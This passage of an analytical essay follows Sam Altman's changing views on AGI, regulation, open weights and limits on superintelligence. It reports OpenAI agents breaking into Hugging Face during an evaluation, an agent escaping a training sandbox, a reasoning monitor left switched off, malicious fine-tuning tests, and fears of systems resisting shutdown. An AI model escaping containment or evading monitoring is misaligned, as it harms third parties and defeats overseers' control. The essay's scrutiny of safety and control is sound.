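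In 2015 the same loop had led him to fear that progress would go vertical, too fast for anyone to control. Ten years later he answered that an exponential always looks vertical when you look ahead and flat when you look back, but is "one smooth curve". This is not very reassuring, because a smooth curve can still climb too fast for people to respond. A decade of research in a month would leave governments little time.

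His plan was to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available, so that no person, company or country held too much of it. He did not say what to do if superintelligence arrived before anyone had solved alignment, though that possibility had worried him in 2015.

Altman still raised his older fears when answering questions, but he wrote much less about them in his essays of the period. At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, he listed three things that scared him. A hostile group might get superintelligence first and use it before others could defend themselves. People might lose control of a system that resisted being switched off. Society might come to rely on AI so heavily that the AI took over without intending to.

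### What AGI came to mean

As Altman grew more confident that he could build AGI, he complained more about the term. In the Bloomberg interview of January 2025 he called it "a very sloppy term". He preferred OpenAI's five levels, which run from chatbots through reasoners, agents and innovators to systems that can do the work of a whole organization, and said that some people would call each of the five AGI. In "Three Observations" he described AGI as "weakly defined", but said it generally meant a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". This definition was less demanding than the Charter's, which required machines to outperform people at most valuable work. He added in a footnote that he was not reinterpreting OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

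In June, at a conference held by the software company Snowflake, he said that the definition of AGI mostly "doesn't matter". Whether one declared AGI in 2026 or 2028, or superintelligence in 2028, 2030 or 2032, was far less important, he said, than that progress continued at its steady exponential rate (AI Magazine, 2025). In August, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, CNBC asked him whether the model brought the world closer to AGI. He replied that AGI was "not a super useful term" (CNBC, carried by Newsio, 2025). He explained that people defined it differently, and that a definition based on the share of the world's work that AI can do is problematic because the work keeps changing.

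Fortune (2025) described the remark as part of a "wholesale vibe shift" in the industry towards pragmatism. That fits the tone of the summer better than it fits Altman's forecasts. He was dropping the term "AGI", but two months earlier he had written that humanity was close to building superintelligence. By the end of the year, Windows Central reported, he was suggesting that AGI might already have been reached.

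Altman has a fair point about the term "AGI", because abilities arrive unevenly and there may be no single day when AGI arrives. But OpenAI had made promises that depend on the term. Its Charter offers to assist a rival that comes close to AGI, and nobody can tell when such a promise applies if the company considers the term meaningless or thinks AGI may already have been reached.

### An intern by September

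In October 2025 Altman replaced the vague milestone with two more specific ones. He posted that OpenAI's internal goals were "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (reproduced in Kellogg, 2025, *Bluesky Thread*). "We may totally fail at this goal," he wrote, but he thought the public should know about it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the intern would significantly speed up human researchers and the later system would run research projects independently.

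OpenAI declared the first goal met in early September 2026, and Altman repeated the claim on stage on September 29, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* gives the company's definition: a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, added that by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures the amount of work the agents did, not its quality, so it does not mean each researcher had gained the equivalent of three colleagues. OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the goal. Even so, "intern" is a fair word for a system that can do several days' worth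 of assigned research, and Altman had named the month almost a year ahead.

OpenAI has wavered on its goal for 2028. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems working in tandem with people. That is much less than an autonomous researcher, and they warned in the same post that automating everything would be dangerous. In September OpenAI returned to the stronger wording, reporting "strong progress" towards an automated AI researcher by that date. It also admitted, as Fortune (2026) noted, that it did "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full recursive self-improvement.

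Altman had made two other dated predictions in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that systems that can "figure out novel insights" would likely arrive in 2026, and that robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first prediction came true early. OpenAI's GPT-5 case studies, published in November 2025, included new proofs of unsolved propositions, though experts guided the model. Altman had described GPT-5's contributions as "very tiny things" in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*. By February 2026, he told an audience in New Delhi that AI could do research-level mathematics and derive new results in theoretical physics. The second prediction is not yet due, and it will be hard to prove wrong because Altman wrote only that such robots "may" arrive, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *The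 Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, and because robots have done tasks in factories for decades.

Altman also clearly shortened his timeline in the New Delhi speech. He said that OpenAI might be "only a couple of years away from early versions of true superintelligence", and that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them, though he conceded that he could be wrong. As recently as December 2025 he had written only that OpenAI was almost certain to build superintelligence within ten years.

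### From licences to a light touch

As Altman came to think superintelligence was closer, he moved away from calling for strict rules. In an opinion article for the Washington Post in July 2024, he presented the future of AI as a choice between a democratic version led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one. He asked for better security at AI laboratories, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and international norms. He now called an agency like the IAEA "just one potential model" for these norms, and he did not ask for licences.

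A month later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that resembled part of what Altman had proposed to Congress in 2023. It would have covered models costing more than $100 million to develop. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill*, developers would have had to test these models for catastrophic risks before deployment and be able to shut them down. The bill also provided for outside audits, but it was milder than Altman's proposals because it required no licence.

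In OpenAI's letter of August 21, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, and that the federal government should handle these risks, particularly where they concern national security. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the letter "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener agreed that Congress would ideally handle the risks, but doubted that it would. Two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, yet "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

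Kwon's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's testimony, which he gave to Congress rather than a state legislature. But Congress had passed no such rules in the fifteen months since, so the evidence in August 2024 favored Wiener's doubt that it would act.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, to testify before the Commerce Committee, whose chairman, Ted Cruz, had called the hearing to discuss how to win the AI race. In 2023 Altman had asked for an agency to license the most capable models, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and independent audits. When Cruz now asked about a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, Altman said it would be "disastrous". He said that federal technical standards could be helpful but were not necessary, and he did not renew his request for audits. He still rejected pure self-regulation, and he wanted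 a single, light federal framework instead of separate rules in fifty states.

His reasons were that the American lead over China was not large, that companies needed to move quickly, and that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be very difficult. He also said he had become more afraid of regulation going too far as he learned more about how the world works. The problem with state rules is a good argument for federal law, but not against a federal licence. His point about China is stronger, because in 2015 he had judged that a little regulation was unlikely to make the United States lose its lead, and it is reasonable to change that judgement when the lead shrinks.

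Altman could have kept both positions. In 2023 he had wanted licences only for models approaching AGI, so he could have told Cruz that requiring approval would be disastrous for existing products but right for those models. He did not make that distinction. A month later he announced that the takeoff had started, which is roughly when his earlier proposal would have begun to apply.

### Open weights

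Competition from China also helped to change Altman's mind about giving models away. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's best public one. R1 was open-weight, meaning that anyone could download its trained parameters and run it. OpenAI had not released the weights of a large language model since GPT-2 in 2019. On January 31, in a Reddit question session, Altman wrote that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing the strategy was not the highest priority.

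OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on August 5, 2025. Altman had postponed them in July to allow more safety tests, because weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. This is the main difficulty with combining open weights and iterative deployment. In February 2023 he had wanted public standards for when to withdraw a model, but developers can't withdraw open-weight models once other people have copied them.

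OpenAI therefore tried to find out beforehand what malicious users might do with the larger model. Its researchers trained the model for misuse, a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they rewarded it for succeeding at tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on security puzzles in a coding environment. They then compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High" capability, the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The altered model did worse than o3 in both fields. It was slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, but the researchers judged that it did not advance the frontier much.

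This is a more serious test than asking an unaltered model for dangerous advice and counting its refusals, since anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. It is less informative about later years, when people will have better training methods and better tools to connect the model to. Comparison with rival models also sets a standard that shifts with each release. If each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than those already available, the danger can grow a lot over many releases.

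Altman made his public case partly on national grounds. He said he was excited for the world to build on an open AI stack "created in the United States, based on democratic values". He had made the same argument in his Washington Post article, and now applied it to a product.

### An agency again, and new principles

In New Delhi, Altman again proposed an international agency. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he said the world "urgently" needs regulation or safeguards and "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and respond quickly when circumstances change. He did not mention the inspections, audits and limits on deployment that he and his co-founders had described in 2023. He spent more of the speech on the danger of one company or country controlling AI, and accepted that sharing control means "some things are going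 to go wrong". In June 2026 he and Pachocki restored one of the stronger powers, writing that such an organization should make it possible to slow frontier development when needed so that safety and alignment can keep pace.

Altman published "Our principles" between the two, on April 26, 2026. Its five principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The resilience principle includes the sentence about working with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious problems before going further.

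Altman's sentence is in some ways broader than the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival. It includes governments, does not depend on anyone being close to AGI, and could apply to a rival that OpenAI considers careless. But it is only a forecast, whereas the Charter commits OpenAI to act and gives an example of what would trigger that commitment. Altman did not say which problems would be serious enough, who would decide that they had been solved, or whether OpenAI would stop if the others refused to. He also promised that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change, yet he did not mention the Charter or explain why its most unusual promise was missing.

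He wrote in the same document that OpenAI should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. OpenAI had done this with its staged release of GPT-2, though Altman now called the worry behind it "misplaced". The feared harm did not occur, but under his own principle that does not show that waiting was a mistake.

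## July to December 2026: training pauses and a call to limit superintelligence

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluator METR. In a podcast interview released a few days after the news broke, Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," using the usual term for the moment when AI surpasses people. He expected it to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world".

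*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted a skeptic, Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group, who pointed out that the agents had not set their own goals. They were trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. The shutdown is evidence that people had kept control. The fact that people assigned the task is less reassuring, because Altman's 2015 argument was about machines that do harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave them.

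By September Altman was describing the break-in as OpenAI's biggest wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). An AI system had left its test environment, entered another company's system and come back with an answer. OpenAI admitted to Time that it already had a warning tool for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not switched it on because it underestimated what the models could do, according to the Chinese technology site ifanr (2026).

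But Altman did not want to rest his case on one incident. On September 2 he told Maria Curi and a colleague, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), that caution was warranted because progress was so rapid and models were becoming superhuman in many abilities. "We are just sailing in unknown waters," he said. He suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". He also said he didn't want to "go too doomer", and that everything had gone quite well so far.

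### Two pauses

OpenAI had already paused some of its reinforcement learning by then. This is the stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well. The pause, which OpenAI announced on August 18, lasted two weeks and applied to the newest models it meant to deploy, the Chinese business news site Yicai (2026) reported. Some of the work had resumed by the time of the announcement, but OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

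Altman said the company wanted its security, alignment and monitoring to keep up with a new jump in capability. Besides the break-in, OpenAI had seen signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the safety policy's "critical" level of hacking ability, which requires stricter internal security. It introduced monitoring that was supposed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Altman added that new models were still coming soon and that the pause would affect later releases.

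OpenAI paused again in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems. This time the company stopped both training and testing its most capable models.

### AGI by the end of the year

Altman did not push back his forecasts after the break-in or the first pause. He spoke with the journalist Alex Heath for more than two hours for *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, Time's cover story of August 26. According to Heath (2026), Altman expected that by the end of 2026 OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. In January 2025 he had said only that AGI would probably arrive before January 2029.

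Outsiders will find this forecast hard to check, because OpenAI may not release the system and Altman decides what to call it. He was a little more definite about the term in September, when Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked whether AGI means AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work. He said yes, then warned against getting "too hung up" on definitions. Brockman had already greeted Astra with "Welcome to the AGI era".

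On that definition, AGI should eventually have a visible effect on the economy. Altman admitted that economic disruption had come more slowly than he expected. At the start of 2025, he thought agents might materially change what companies produce within the year. The delay suggests that he has been better at predicting what AI will be able to do than how soon it will change other people's work. It does not refute the AGI forecast, because businesses take time to adopt even very capable systems.

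### Safety cases and the Security Council

In the Fortune interview, published on September 15, Altman said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case. OpenAI would have to show that people could control and monitor the model and that it was aligned with what they intended. In 2025 Altman had told the Senate that a heavy-handed system of government approval would be "disastrous". A safety case is also a form of prior approval, but under the requirement Altman described, OpenAI would judge its own safety case.

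Altman also called for common standards among developers for building, testing, monitoring and aligning models, and thought the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while competing for the lead. On September 23 he told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for the most capable AI, as Constantin recalled in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

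The US government rejected global governance of AI. This is a serious problem for Altman's proposal, because he had argued in 2023 that the United States could use its hold on the chip supply to bring other countries along, and only the US government can use that leverage. The White House Accords offered a narrower route. Altman noted in November that AI companies had agreed under the accords to establish standards and best practices for safety.

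### Why limit an AI that does what people want?

On November 30, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* under their own names and OpenAI's. They gave one reason for both building and limiting AI, that it should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in charge of the future. They said they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control, and thought every leading laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

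They proposed two principles. First, there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Second, a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passes each capability threshold.

Altman had usually presented alignment as the main technical problem, and in *The Gentle Singularity* he had planned to solve it first. He and Brockman now argued that solving it might not be enough, because even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

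Suppose an aligned system recommends a plan that nobody can understand. People can still accept or reject the plan, but they cannot judge whether it is good. If the system is usually right, they will probably get used to accepting whatever it recommends, so that they keep the formal power to decide while the system makes the decisions. Altman had listed this as the last of his three fears at the Federal Reserve conference in 2025.

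Even if a system that truly pursued its makers' intentions would explain itself, and hold back where they could not understand it, people would be relying on the system to limit itself and would have no good way of telling whether it had.

Altman applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement (RSI) on a podcast from the investment firm a16z, released on December 6. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quoted him as saying he was "not super-high" in confidence that developers could "push the button on full RSI" without anything going wrong for people. He therefore wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He thought these limits mattered more than a rule that everybody should get to use a model before its developer uses it for automated research. He called himself a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and admitted that he had found the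 conclusion hard to accept. He also said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", although in July he had said it was already in the singularity.

Altman didn't think the limit had to last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". This is the weakest part of the proposal, because new models arrive every few months and nobody expects people to improve nearly that fast. A limit that moved only with human ability would hardly move. Most of the loosening would have to come from growing confidence in safety methods, so it would matter a great deal who judged those methods.

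### Measuring intelligence by prediction

In 2023 Altman and his co-founders suggested capping the yearly growth of AI capability but did not say how to measure it. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. He therefore recommended that developers compare how well their models predict and base shared safety standards on the result. He published OpenAI's own scores even though they would give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Altman called this "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile", in a post quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

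The score is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If those N tokens had probabilities p1 to pN, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.08 and 1.39. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens each time would also score 4, while a perfect predictor would score 1.

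OpenAI reports the average before taking the exponential, which researchers call the cross-entropy loss, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexität messen* (2026). GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1, so the typical (geometric mean) probability of the right token rose from 37 to 47 percent. That gain looks modest given the difference in ability between the first ChatGPT and a model that does original mathematics.

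Scores depend on the text used for testing. Nobody can compare GPT-2's 8.6 on LAMBADA with GPT-3.5's 2.7, because OpenAI measured the later score on its own internal code, which it keeps out of training so that a model cannot memorize the answers. Other companies don't have the code, so they have to test on something else. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan published his company's curve on December 4 and noted that the two companies' scales were not comparable for this reason.

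Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4. Another splits the same word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. The whole word still has a probability of 1/4, but the perplexity is 2. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Developers could avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of tokens, but they would still need to agree on a text.

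It is harder to infer how dangerous a model is from how well it predicts text. Perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart but had similar perplexity, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period at later stages of training. Kaplan gave the example of GPT-4o and o1, which have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. He warned that if a rule capped pretraining alone, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

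OpenAI's own conduct supports Kaplan's point. In August it was worried enough to pause reinforcement learning, but a limit on perplexity would not have required the pause. Nobody can predict a new ability from the perplexity score, either. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score.

Perplexity is still better than nothing, and probably better than counting chips, because it also reflects progress from using the same chips more efficiently. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, called it a natural metric to track and set limits around. It would make more sense as one of several triggers than as the only one.

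In addition to using the score, Altman and Brockman wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. That is a sensible start, but the events of July suggest a stricter test. OpenAI had a tool for monitoring its agents' reasoning but had left it off, so developers should have to show both that they can monitor their models and that they are doing so.

### No number, inspector or penalty

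Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies complied, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026) called their post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*. OpenAI presents the post as a starting point, and Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

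A company can reasonably leave that decision to society, and a limit can still be valid if it changes over time. But it constrains nobody until somebody picks a number. The absence of inspectors is harder to excuse, because Altman himself proposed them in 2023. Kaplan's reply to Pachocki did include evaluators working inside the laboratories. In practice, OpenAI has accepted outside scrutiny, at least by invitation. It let Cotra and two colleagues work on its premises for a total of six days to investigate the break-in, though it could redact their report.

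In *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) found it absurd that the head of one of the largest AI companies was complaining about the speed of AI. "If only there was someone who could do something about it," he wrote. Altman and Brockman answer that without shared rules, cautious companies fall behind careless ones.

This is a real problem, but companies can evidently do something on their own, since OpenAI paused twice. On the day the post came out, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. These steps don't show that either company would stop for a year while its rivals carried on, and the case for shared rules is much stronger for a pause of that kind.

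### Can outsiders trust a pause?

Some people online suspected that the August pause was marketing, or that laboratories would learn to blame safety when a training run went badly. Yicai observed that outsiders can hardly tell the difference. OpenAI had commercial troubles. Its revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6.7 billion in the second, but its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion that quarter. Altman had also told Time that OpenAI was behind where it had wanted to be in pretraining research.

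OpenAI promised a technical report on what it had learned, and Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". The company's financial losses can support either side, since they gave it a motive to disguise a failure and also a strong motive to keep going. Later events mostly favour OpenAI's account. It released Astra in early September, and Fortune judged that the model had helped to cement its place at the front of the race. The scores it published in November show its pretraining improving quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. But they do not show why the largest reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold in August, and the only public evidence on that point is OpenAI's own account.
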